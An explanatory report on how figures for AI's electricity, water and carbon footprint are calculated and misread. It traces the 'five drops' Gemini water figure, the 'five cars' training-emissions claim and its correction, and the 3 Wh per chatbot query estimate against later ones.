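# Contested numbers about AI's harms: how estimates of energy, water and catastrophic risk are made, spread and misread

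## What goes into an estimate of AI's footprint?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night and often evaporate water to keep cool. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) cites projections that data centres will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, up from 1.7% in 2025. Public debate about AI's effects on the environment, and about graver harms such as a catastrophe it might cause, relies on a small number of figures. Almost none of the environmental figures are measured directly. Many large operators do not disclose how much water their data centres use, so companies, academics and journalists calculate it from what they know or assume.

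Two estimates of the water used for a single chatbot query differ by a factor of more than 170, yet both can be right. Google puts the figure at 0.26 millilitres (mL), about five drops, for its Gemini assistant (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). The French developer Mistral puts it at 45 mL, about three tablespoons, for its assistant Le Chat (Mistral AI, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, 2025). Google counted the water its data centres consume for cooling, while Mistral also counted impacts further up the supply chain, such as the manufacture of servers. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, said of the two figures at a 2025 briefing that "all of the numbers can be correct within their own context", but that direct comparisons without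 that context mean little (Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*).

A headline number is a single figure that circulates without the method, range and date that gave it meaning. "Five drops" of water, the estimate for the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025, became one. Eighteen months later, Mukherjee (2026) was still explaining in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that the figure leaves out the water that power plants use.

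### From electricity to carbon and water

Most footprint estimates begin with electricity. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, give the standard formula:

energy = hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The excess over 1 comes from cooling and electrical losses. Patterson and colleagues, who work at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, put the industry average for 2020 at 1.58 and the figure for the large cloud companies at about 1.10.

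The formula was written for training, which means building a model by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. It also works for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. For inference, the analyst must also divide a machine's energy among requests, because each machine serves many people.

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The specialised chips that run the model use 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) on one query. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a chip drawing 360 watts uses 0.10 Wh in a second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh. Adding the host machines around the chips, and the idle machines kept ready for busy periods, brings the total to 0.16 Wh. Multiplying that by a PUE of 1.25 gives 0.20 Wh.

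To estimate carbon emissions, analysts multiply energy by carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity. With the same model, chips and reply, the invented query emits 0.08 g on a grid at 400 grams per kWh and 0.01 g on a grid at 50. Real grids differ by similar amounts. Patterson and colleagues give 429 grams per kWh for the average data centre in 2020 and 88 for a Google site in Oklahoma. Analysts must also choose between using the local grid's intensity (location-based accounting) and crediting a company for the clean energy it buys (market-based accounting).

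Water has two main parts. On-site water cools the data centre, and off-site water goes into generating its electricity. Masanet writes the sum this way:

water = (computing energy × on-site water rate) + (computing energy × PUE × grid water rate)

The on-site rate, which engineers call water usage effectiveness, applies only to the energy used by the computing equipment, while the grid's off-site rate applies to all the electricity the building draws. At 1 litre per kWh on site, the invented query's 0.16 Wh of computing uses 0.16 mL of water. At 3 litres per kWh off site, its 0.20 Wh of total electricity uses 0.60 mL.

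| Invented query | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | assumed | 0.10 Wh |
| With host machines and idle capacity | assumed | 0.16 Wh |
| Whole data centre | 0.16 Wh × 1.25 | 0.20 Wh |
| Carbon, grid at 400 g/kWh | 0.20 Wh × 400 g/kWh | 0.08 g |
| Carbon, grid at 50 g/kWh | 0.20 Wh × 50 g/kWh | 0.01 g |
| On-site water | 0.16 Wh × 1 L/kWh | 0.16 mL |
| Off-site water | 0.20 Wh × 3 L/kWh | 0.60 mL |

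A company that reported only cooling water for this query would publish 0.16 mL and omit nearly four-fifths of the 0.76 mL total. Adding the off-site water used by power plants multiplies the figure by less than five, so at rates like these it cannot alone explain the gap between Google's number and Mistral's. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the hardware, the electricity supply and the treatment of manufacturing.

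On-site water use can be zero. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that one body of language-model research used 15.9 million litres of water, all of it off site, because the data centre cooled its machines in a closed loop without evaporation. But cooling without evaporation has often used more electricity. If the invented data centre used no water on site and its PUE rose to 1.40, total water would fall only from 0.76 to 0.67 mL, and carbon on the dirtier grid would rise from 0.08 to 0.09 g.

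### Operational or embodied, withdrawn or consumed, median or mean

So far, the invented query has included only operational impact, which comes from running equipment. Embodied impact comes from making it, including mining, chip fabrication and construction. Analysts usually leave it out because they lack data. Mistral included it, but had to approximate the impact of manufacturing its chips because no reliable inventory existed, and called its whole study a first approximation. Bahi (2026) found no per-task value that counted embodied energy in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of the energy AI uses to answer requests. Of the 31 data-centre water studies that Masanet reviewed, five estimated embodied water.

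Water estimates also depend on whether they count withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is the water someone takes from a river, aquifer or other source. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines consumption as withdrawal minus discharge, which is the water that evaporates or otherwise leaves the local supply. The two may be close for a data centre; Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws. They can differ widely for power plants, because some plants pass river water through once and return nearly all of it warm. Masanet reports withdrawal rates from zero to more than 200 litres per kWh, and consumption rates from zero to less than 5. At 200 litres per kWh, the invented query would withdraw 40 mL of water off-site, compared with the 0.60 mL it consumes.

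Estimates of hydropower's water use vary because analysts can validly attribute either all or part of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity. In one American dataset that Masanet examined, the rate is 84 litres per kWh if the analyst attributes all of it to electricity. The rate is 4.32 litres per kWh if the analyst subtracts the water the land would have lost anyway and divides the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and the reservoir's other uses.

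An estimate of energy per query can report the median, which is the middle value when all queries are ranked by energy use, or the mean, which is the total divided by the number of queries. A few very long requests raise the mean but barely change the median, so the median is a fair description of an ordinary request but a poor basis for totals. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a large model. Multiplying that by a billion queries a day gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour is a million kWh). The paper's total for a billion queries is 0.7 gigawatt-hours, because the mean is higher than the median and because the total includes an extra 31% for spare machines, uneven demand and networking.

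### The choices that move a result

The system boundary defines what an estimate counts and leaves out. For the invented query, counting only the chips gives 0.10 Wh, while counting the whole data centre gives 0.20 Wh. Boundaries vary widely in practice. Of 132 energy estimates in Bahi's database, 127 count the chips and 94 fully count cooling and other building overhead, but only one fully counts idle machines.

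The energy used per query depends on the hardware and how busy it is. If the chip in the invented query could serve two people in the same second at the same power, each person's share would halve. Commercial services constantly group requests into batches to do this. Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that estimates that ignored batching and similar techniques were 4 to 20 times too high for large services. Their own model tends to underestimate energy use because it takes its speeds from benchmarks of fully loaded machines, but most of the published measurements they collected from busy systems fall within their estimated range.

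An estimate also needs a unit, such as a query, a model, a company or a country. A hypothetical query that uses 0.20 Wh would barely affect a household's electricity bill, but a billion of them a day would make a steady draw of about 8 megawatts. Patterson and colleagues calculate that training GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, took about 0.012% of Microsoft's energy consumption that year, which on their figures is about 1.3 million kWh. A critic who wants a large number and a company that wants a small one can therefore both use the same data. "A query" can also mean very different amounts of work. Bahi's reference value is 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 150 Wh for one task given to a coding agent, a program that calls a model many times. The 150 Wh figure rests on a single analyst's logs.

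The counterfactual is what would have happened without the activity under study. The invented example query added the full 0.20 Wh to the world's electricity use if the user would otherwise have done nothing, but almost none if they would have asked an identical rival service the same question. In *Beyond Counting Carbon*, Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025) reworked one published assessment of an AI system's carbon impact to fit the principles that most accounting frameworks share, and the result changed greatly.

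The date of an estimate matters more for AI than for most industries. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A recent estimate can also rely on old data. A 2025 projection of American data centres' water use to 2030 used a grid water rate that Masanet traced back through two earlier publications to data from 1995 to 2000.

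These choices multiply. Masanet took the assumptions that published studies had made about American data centres in 2030 and combined them at their extremes:

| Assumption for the US in 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for computing | 295 billion kWh | 612 billion kWh |
| On-site water per kWh of computing | 0.22 L | 2.5 L |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Off-site water per kWh of total electricity | 1.11 L | 7.6 L |

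The water formula gives about 0.4 trillion litres a year with the low column's values and about 9.7 trillion with the high column's, a 24-fold difference. Disagreement about how much computing there will be accounts for only a factor of two. The remaining factor of about twelve comes from assumptions about cooling and power plants, which headlines seldom mention. The high estimate is less plausible because it assumes mostly air-cooled machines and evaporative cooling in 2030, although the industry is moving towards liquid cooling. Still, every value in both columns comes from a study that someone could cite.

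### Three ways for a figure to go wrong

Some wrong figures are errors of arithmetic or fact. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* gave 0.003 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, but the figure in Google's paper is 0.03. The paper also gives two different water figures for the same narrower version of its calculation, 0.12 mL in a table and 0.15 mL in the text. Errors like these are the easiest to settle because anyone with the source can check them.

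An unstated choice is harder to deal with, because the figure may still be sound. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. That is close to several independent estimates, but he gave no method, and Bahi lists it among five estimates that state no boundary. Masanet found similar gaps in academic work, where 85% of the studies that estimated off-site water did not explain how they treated evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Elsworth and colleagues explain in the body of their paper that they count only water for cooling, but their abstract gives the 0.26 mL figure without that limit. A boundary can be stated briefly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, prints Google's and Mistral's water figures together and adds a clause to each on what it includes.

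The remaining error is applying a sound figure to the wrong thing. For the invented query, 0.16 mL is correct for cooling water but almost five times too low for total water. Oviedo and colleagues object to critics' figures that use a benchmark run without batching to describe a commercial chatbot. The error is also common in comparisons with daily life. The average American home takes in 522 litres a day for indoor use, but much of that goes back down the drain, so dividing a data centre's consumption by 522 compares water that has evaporated with water that mostly has not. Google's researchers did something similar when they called their 0.26 mL "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates, which included Mistral's 45 mL, a figure with a much wider boundary.

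## How did "five cars" become the carbon cost of training an AI model?

Since 2019, journalists and researchers have repeated the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The figure comes from an estimate, made outside Google, of the emissions from one Google experiment. The estimate was wrong about how Google ran the experiment, and it used reasonable average values for hardware and data centers that did not match Google's. Readers then took the result as the emissions from training AI models in general, although the experiment was not an ordinary training run.

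### A search for a better design

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the carbon emissions from training the language models of the day. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They trained several published models for up to a day each and recorded how much power the processors drew. They then multiplied that power by the training times the models' developers had reported, by a PUE of 1.58, and by the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh.

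Most of the estimates were small. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind later chatbots, came in two sizes. Training the smaller one took 12 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and emitted an estimated 26 pounds (12 kg) of carbon dioxide. The estimate for the larger one was 192 pounds. For BERT, a Google language model, it was 1,438 pounds, which the paper compared to a flight across the United States.

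One result was far larger, at 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. It was for a neural architecture search that David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang had run at Google. In such a search, a program looks for a better model design by making variants of a known one, training each briefly, dropping the weak ones and making new variants from the rest. The Google search tried about 15,000 candidates and dropped more than 13,000 at the first checkpoint, but it still took 979 million training steps, each an adjustment of a model's internal numbers. An ordinary run of the larger Transformer took 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues in effect counted the search as about 3,260 such runs.

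For scale, they listed the emissions of some familiar activities next to their results. An average car emits 126,000 pounds (57 tonnes) over its lifetime, including fuel. The "five cars" figure comes from dividing 626,155 pounds by 126,000, which gives 4.97.

The search supported one of the paper's main arguments, that developing a model can emit far more carbon than training the final version. The other evidence came from the researchers' records of developing their own language-processing model, which took 172 days and 4,789 training jobs. Training that model once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, while all the experiments behind it emitted 78,468 pounds, about 36 tonnes. The later correction did not change the 78,468-pound figure.

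### The 88-fold correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had actually emitted 3.2 tonnes. Most of them worked at Google, and they included all three researchers who had run the search, so they could look up figures that outsiders had to infer.

The largest part of the correction comes from the size of the models and batches used in the search. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate was as large as the larger Transformer and trained on full-sized batches. A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment. The Google team had used a small stand-in task to save time and money, and scaled up only the best designs at the end. The stand-in used the smaller Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computing time per step, and batches of 4,096 instead of 32,768, which reduces that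 time by another factor of eight. Together, these differences reduce the computing time per step by a factor of 18.7.

Such shortcuts are normal in architecture search. *Primer* (2021) describes a later Google search in which researchers tried about 25,000 candidates and used seven hours of training as a proxy for a full day's.

The rest of the correction concerns the hardware and data centre used for the search. The 2019 estimate assumed GPUs in an average American data centre, but Google had used its own TPU chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy, in a Georgia data centre with a PUE of 1.10.

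| Correction | Divide by | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 |
| Smaller model | 2.3 | 122 |
| Smaller batches | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPUs in place of GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre in place of an average one | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Clean electricity played no part, because the carbon intensity of Google's supply in Georgia that month was almost the same as the American average.

The factor of 18.7 corrects a factual misunderstanding, since nobody had run the search at full size. The remaining factor of about five comes from assuming average hardware and an average building, which are sensible defaults for estimating what such a search would emit at a typical organisation. Patterson and colleagues made this distinction, describing the estimate as 18.7 times too high for the average organisation and 88 times too high for one as efficient as Google. The fair replacement for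 "five cars" is about a quarter of a car (15.2 tonnes) for a typical organisation, and about one-eighteenth of a car for what Google did.

One of the original inputs was too low. Strubell and colleagues put the power draw at 189 watts per GPU, including its share of the server's processor and memory. Google's researchers measured 296 watts when they trained the larger Transformer on the same type of GPU and counted all the equipment in the rack. Using their wattage would raise the typical organisation's 15.2 tonnes to about 24. They put emissions from one ordinary run of the larger Transformer in an average American data centre at 136 kg, against 87 kg in the 2019 paper. The 2019 method therefore did not always overstate emissions, and researchers still use it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the cumulative footprint of open-source AI, cites both the 2019 and 2021 papers as sources for its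 accounting.

The 2019 paper contained a clue to its mistake. It priced the search at up to $3.2 million on GPUs but only up to $147,000 on TPUs, a 22-fold gap. For BERT, switching chips changed the price by less than a factor of two. The TPU price was based on 32,623 hours of computing, almost exactly the 32,633 hours that Google's researchers later reported. Strubell and colleagues had the right amount of computing for TPUs, but they left the carbon column blank because the chips' power draw was not public. With the 208 watts that Google's researchers disclosed in 2021, the same method would have given about 4.6 tonnes.

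The researchers who corrected the estimate acknowledged the "considerable effort" behind it and agreed that the details needed to get it right were scattered across several subsections of Google's paper on the search. In a 2022 follow-up, Patterson and colleagues called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". They thanked Strubell for several suggestions, including the idea of adding figures for five recent large models, and recommended that developers publish their energy use and emissions so that outsiders don't have to reconstruct them.

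Google had an interest in the outcome, since it rents out the chips and data centres that the correction presents favourably. But the factor of 18.7 does not depend on Google's equipment, and anyone can check it against the published description of the search.

### One search, many training runs

Even a correct figure for the search would not have measured the emissions from training a model. Researchers run a search once for a given kind of problem and range of possible designs, and anyone can then train the resulting design as often as they like. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to simulating an LED bulb on a supercomputer to improve its design. Counting the whole search's emissions toward every model is like adding the simulation's emissions to those of every bulb.

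The layout of the 2019 paper made the confusion easy. Its summary table lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", directly below the larger Transformer. A careful reader could still have seen the difference, because the table gives 192 pounds for the Transformer and 626,155 pounds for the search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces how this table reached the press through an author's tweet.

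Researchers made the same error as journalists. According to Patterson and colleagues, some papers stated that the Evolved Transformer, the design that the search produced, took more than two million GPU-hours and millions of dollars to train, and emitted as much as five cars. Training a medium-sized version took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg. The five-car figure, 284 tonnes, is about 120,000 times as high because it combines two errors. The estimate for the search was 88 times too high, and the papers treated the search as one training run, though it emitted about 1,350 times as much.

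The 120,000-fold gap is the most quotable figure, but it also depends on a choice that favours Google, which published it. The 2.4 kg figure assumes a data centre in Iowa and credits Google with the clean electricity it bought on the same local grid in the same hours. Without that credit, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg for the same run, which shrinks the gap to about 20,000-fold. The search figure of 3.2 tonnes includes no such credit, so the ratio of 1,350 compares emissions under different electricity supplies. The search used 7,500 kWh and the training run 30 kWh, a ratio of 250. Readers who mistook the search for a training run were badly wrong by any of these measures.

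A search can also prevent more emissions than it causes. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot model, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes compared with the ordinary Transformer, 15 times what the search had emitted. The saving depends heavily on the size of the model. For the small translation model in the same paper, the new design saved about 10 kWh per training run, so it would take about 750 runs to save as much energy as the search used.

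### When five cars became too few

Patterson and colleagues, whose paper cut the original estimate from 284 tonnes to 3.2, also used data from OpenAI to estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 had emitted 552 tonnes. That is nearly ten car lifetimes, and more than the original estimate.

Strubell returned to the subject in *Misinformation by Omission*, which she wrote with Luccioni and two others. They agree that people had misused "five cars" to represent AI training in general, and point to the 26-pound run in the original paper. They add that the search resembles the initial large-scale training of today's language models, because organisations do both rarely, at great expense, and reuse the result. They argue that "five cars" is now usually too low for such training. Google reports about 1,248 tonnes for a family of its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family,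 which is 40 times the 2019 estimate, or about 200 car lifetimes.

The reply is right about the large models, but it does not settle the original dispute. It repeats the 284-tonne figure behind "five cars" without mentioning the stand-in task or the 88-fold correction. The comparison with large-scale training is also loose, because a search produces a design that someone must still train, while Meta's 11,390 tonnes is the figure for producing finished models.

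The most detailed recent disclosure comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and covers the Olmo 3 family of four open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts their final training runs at 647 tonnes. Experiments and failed runs added 2,757 tonnes, generating artificial training data added 675, and making the hardware added 172, for a total of about 4,251. The table compares these figures with others, most of them from the models' developers.

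| Model or family | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Multiple of 284 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | 1.9 | Final training, estimated with OpenAI's data |
| Llama 3 family (2024) | 11,390 | 40 | Final training |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 1,354 | 4.8 | Final training |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 20,400 | 72 | Training and 18 months of use |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 647 | 2.3 | Final training of four models |
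| Olmo 3, whole project | 4,251 | 15 | Development, data, training and hardware |

The rows use different boundaries, so the models can't be ranked from them. *Expert Assessment* reports Mistral's total, which combines training with use. Mistral did not publish the energy consumption behind that total.

The Olmo figures bear out the argument that the 2019 search was meant to support. Development took 82% of the computing time, not counting data generation, so a report that covered only the final runs would understate the impact about fivefold. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* also cites a separate estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. Readers of the 2019 paper had counted the emissions from one-time development as part of every training run. Most companies that publish any figures now cover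 only the final run, which leaves development out altogether.

Most models, however, emit far less than the five-car figure. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes in total, give or take 24,000. That averages about 12 tonnes per model, but the typical model emits less because a small number of very large runs produce most of the emissions. Meta disclosed 8,930 tonnes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which equals about a seventh of the total.

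These estimates are rough, because fewer than 0.2% of the models on the site disclose any environmental footprint. For the rest, Wang and colleagues used whatever information was available about computing, hardware and location, and filled the gaps with averages. They tested the method on 292 models whose developers had published emissions. After they excluded unreliable disclosures and extreme results, about three-quarters of their estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. They estimated 1,010 tonnes for one Llama 3 model, while Meta had disclosed 1,900.

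The 2019 estimate concerned one search and was wrong about it, and the growth of the largest models does not change that. But the correction does not show that training emissions are negligible. People who cite the 88-fold error to dismiss the footprint of a modern language model make the same mistake as those who quoted "five cars" as the footprint of training in general, because both generalize from a single experiment. Emissions vary too widely for one number to cover every model. The disclosed figures that Luccioni and colleagues collected run from 0.3 tonnes for a tiny research model to 8,930 tonnes, a range of nearly 30,000-fold.

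For many of the largest models, the public again depends on outside estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted 72,816 tons, which Quartz converted to the lifetime emissions of roughly 1,000 cars. The report still takes its figure for a car's lifetime emissions from the 2019 paper. Its model data come from the research group Epoch AI, which infers undisclosed computing from hardware and usage, from a model's design and training data or, failing those, from its benchmark scores. The estimate for Grok 4 may be close to the truth, but a wrong assumption about how xAI trained the model could make it wrong by a large factor, as happened with the 2019 estimate,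 and only xAI has the records to check it.

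## Why do estimates of the energy in one chatbot query differ so much?

The best-known figure is that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The main estimates published since 2025 range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh for an ordinary text query, but reach tens of watt-hours or more for long or difficult requests. Some of this variation reflects real differences in models, chips and requests. Much of the rest comes from assumptions about reply length and how many users share a machine at once, which only the companies can check.

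### A remark about cost

The "ten times" figure originally referred to money. In February 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He expected the expense to fall quickly and called it "a couple year problem at worst", according to *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), Inquirer Business's reprint of the Reuters story.

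The energy figure for a search is much older. Google (2009) put it at 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, in a blog post rebutting a claim that one search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. The figure included the energy used to build the search index, but Google did not publish the calculation.

De Vries (2023), then a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam, multiplied 0.3 Wh by ten to get "approximately 3 Wh per LLM interaction" in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a four-page commentary in the journal *Joule*.

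Later papers disagree about how he made the estimate. Luccioni and colleagues trace the figure to Hennessy's remark and the 2009 blog post. Elsworth and colleagues, writing for Google, describe a calculation from chip specifications, the size of the model and the length of prompts and replies. The commentary supports Luccioni and colleagues' account of where the 3 Wh came from, but their account leaves out a second step, which probably explains Google's description.

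In that step, de Vries checked his result against a cost model of ChatGPT from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to answer 195 million requests a day. De Vries assumed every server drew its maximum 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, which comes to 564,000 kWh a day, or "at most" 2.9 Wh per request. Google's researchers attribute the assumptions about model size and reply length to de Vries, but Patel and Ahmad made them.

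Both the 3 and the 2.9 are weak estimates, so their match does little to confirm either. As Luccioni and colleagues point out, Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which ran its computers. Patel and Ahmad had no inside data either, and asked readers to challenge their assumptions. Also, a ratio of costs equals a ratio of energy only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs, and for chatbots that share was small. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, the 564,000 kWh would cost about $56,000 a day, or 8% of the $694,444 that Patel and Ahmad estimated for ChatGPT's computing.

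The "ten times" figure was uncertain even as a comparison of costs. The Reuters story also gave a Morgan Stanley estimate of 0.2 cents per Google search. Patel and Ahmad estimated 0.36 cents per ChatGPT query, less than twice as much, although the two estimates may not cover the same expenses.

De Vries's commentary also gives 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a Google search with a chatbot built in, but the higher figure mixes two different numbers of searches. Patel and Ahmad estimated that such a service would need 512,821 servers, which would use 80 million kWh a day. De Vries divided that energy by 9 billion searches a day, but Patel and Ahmad had sized the fleet for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh, the same as for ChatGPT, because Patel and Ahmad assumed the same model for both.

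### How Epoch AI got a tenth of that

In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, used about 0.3 Wh. OpenAI had not published the model's size or power use, so Epoch AI calculated the figure by multiplying a series of assumed values.

A chatbot writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. It produces each token using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and those in use are called active. To produce each token, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations for every active parameter.

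| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work per token | 100 billion active parameters, 2 operations each | 200 billion operations |
| Work per reply | 500 tokens | 100 trillion operations |
| Time at top speed | Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second | 0.1 seconds |
| Time at realistic speed | 10% utilisation | 1 second |
| Energy | 1,500 watts per chip, at 70% of maximum power | 1,050 watt-seconds, or 0.3 Wh |

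The 1,500 watts cover the chip and its share of the power used by the server and the building. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a service achieves. Epoch AI inferred the 10% partly from the prices charged by companies that hosted a large open model, which were more than ten times what the computing would have cost at full speed.

Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for several inputs. Its best guess for GPT-4o's total size was 200 billion parameters, but it used 400 billion and assumed that a quarter were active. It also assumed 500-token replies, although replies in a large set of real conversations averaged about 260 tokens.

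Hennessy's remark has no components to compare with these, but the SemiAnalysis model behind the 2.9 Wh does. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the reply and the number of active parameters, the tenfold fall breaks down like this:

| | 2023 cost model | Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowers energy by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 4 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 |
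| Everything else | A100 chips, about 810 watts each | H100 chips, 1,050 watts each | about 1.4 |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | about 10 |

The last factor is the net effect of a faster chip, a higher power draw per chip and different assumptions about utilisation. The split is approximate. Epoch AI thinks the 2023 model also counted 4,000 tokens of input, in which case length would account for even more of the fall.

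The biggest factor is therefore a different guess about the length of ChatGPT's replies, not a difference in efficiency. With 500-token replies, the 2023 model would have given about 0.7 Wh for the ChatGPT of early 2023. The 3 Wh estimate was probably too high when de Vries published it, and became more so as chips improved and language models got smaller.

Epoch AI's estimate is also uncertain. The group calculated that other reasonable assumptions could put the figure as low as about 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh, a range that includes the older estimate.

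Long inputs raise the energy much further. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages. The model compares every token of the input with every other, so for very long inputs the work grows with the square of the length. The system does this work once, when the user uploads a document, and stores the results for later messages. Developers have also found ways to process long inputs with less computation, though Epoch AI did not know which of them OpenAI used.

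### What Google measured

Google can measure quantities that Epoch AI had to assume. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy used by the machines that served Gemini, including those running the smaller models that sort and route requests, and divided it by the number of prompts. They reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025.

| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
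| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

They also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh by a narrower method, to show what many benchmarks would have found. Counting only the AI chips lowers the result from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and including only the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt lowers it to 0.10 Wh.

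Even the wider figure leaves out model training, data storage, the network between the user and Google, and the user's own device. It covers only text prompts in the Gemini apps, so it doesn't show how much energy it takes to generate an image or a video. Google did not publish the length of the prompts and replies, the mix of models or the hardware, which makes the figure hard to compare with other estimates.

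Google's median figure is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the median across individual prompts. Google calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh, and a large one answers the other 40% at an average of 5 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, while the mean would be about 2.1 Wh. Google's figure would stay the same even if the large model's average rose to 50 Wh.

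Elsworth and colleagues chose the median partly because the extreme prompts that distort the mean vary a lot over time. But Google did not publish the mean, so nobody outside the company can calculate Gemini's total energy consumption from the median of 0.24 Wh.

Using a median also affects the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt that Google reported over the year to May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The improvements it lists include smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. When Google moves ordinary prompts to such a model, the median can drop sharply even if demanding prompts use as much energy as before.

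### Batching, hardware and the higher estimates

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft took a third approach, simulating 10,000 queries to each of several open models. They used published speeds for servers with eight H100 chips and varied the reply length, the power draw and the data center's energy overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters and replies with a median of 300 tokens, they estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For replies about 15 times longer, the median was 3.91 Wh. The abstract of the final version, published in *Joule* in 2026, gives the same figures.

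The paper's claim that well-known estimates were 4 to 20 times too high comes from comparing them with its own results for the same or similar models:

| Earlier estimate | Wh | Microsoft's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, average ChatGPT query | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| International Energy Agency, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |
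| International Energy Agency, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 4 |

The second, third and fourth rows include Microsoft's adjustment for the lower numerical precision that commercial services use. Oviedo and colleagues attribute all four gaps mainly to tests that ignored batching. That explanation does not fit de Vries's figure, which came from a remark about cost and a model of a commercial service rather than a test. The main problem with his figure was the assumed length of the replies.

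Batching, or processing several requests at once, matters a great deal for the other estimates. To produce one token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Batching lets each fetch serve several requests. A chip that handles one request at a time spends most of its time waiting for memory while still drawing power.

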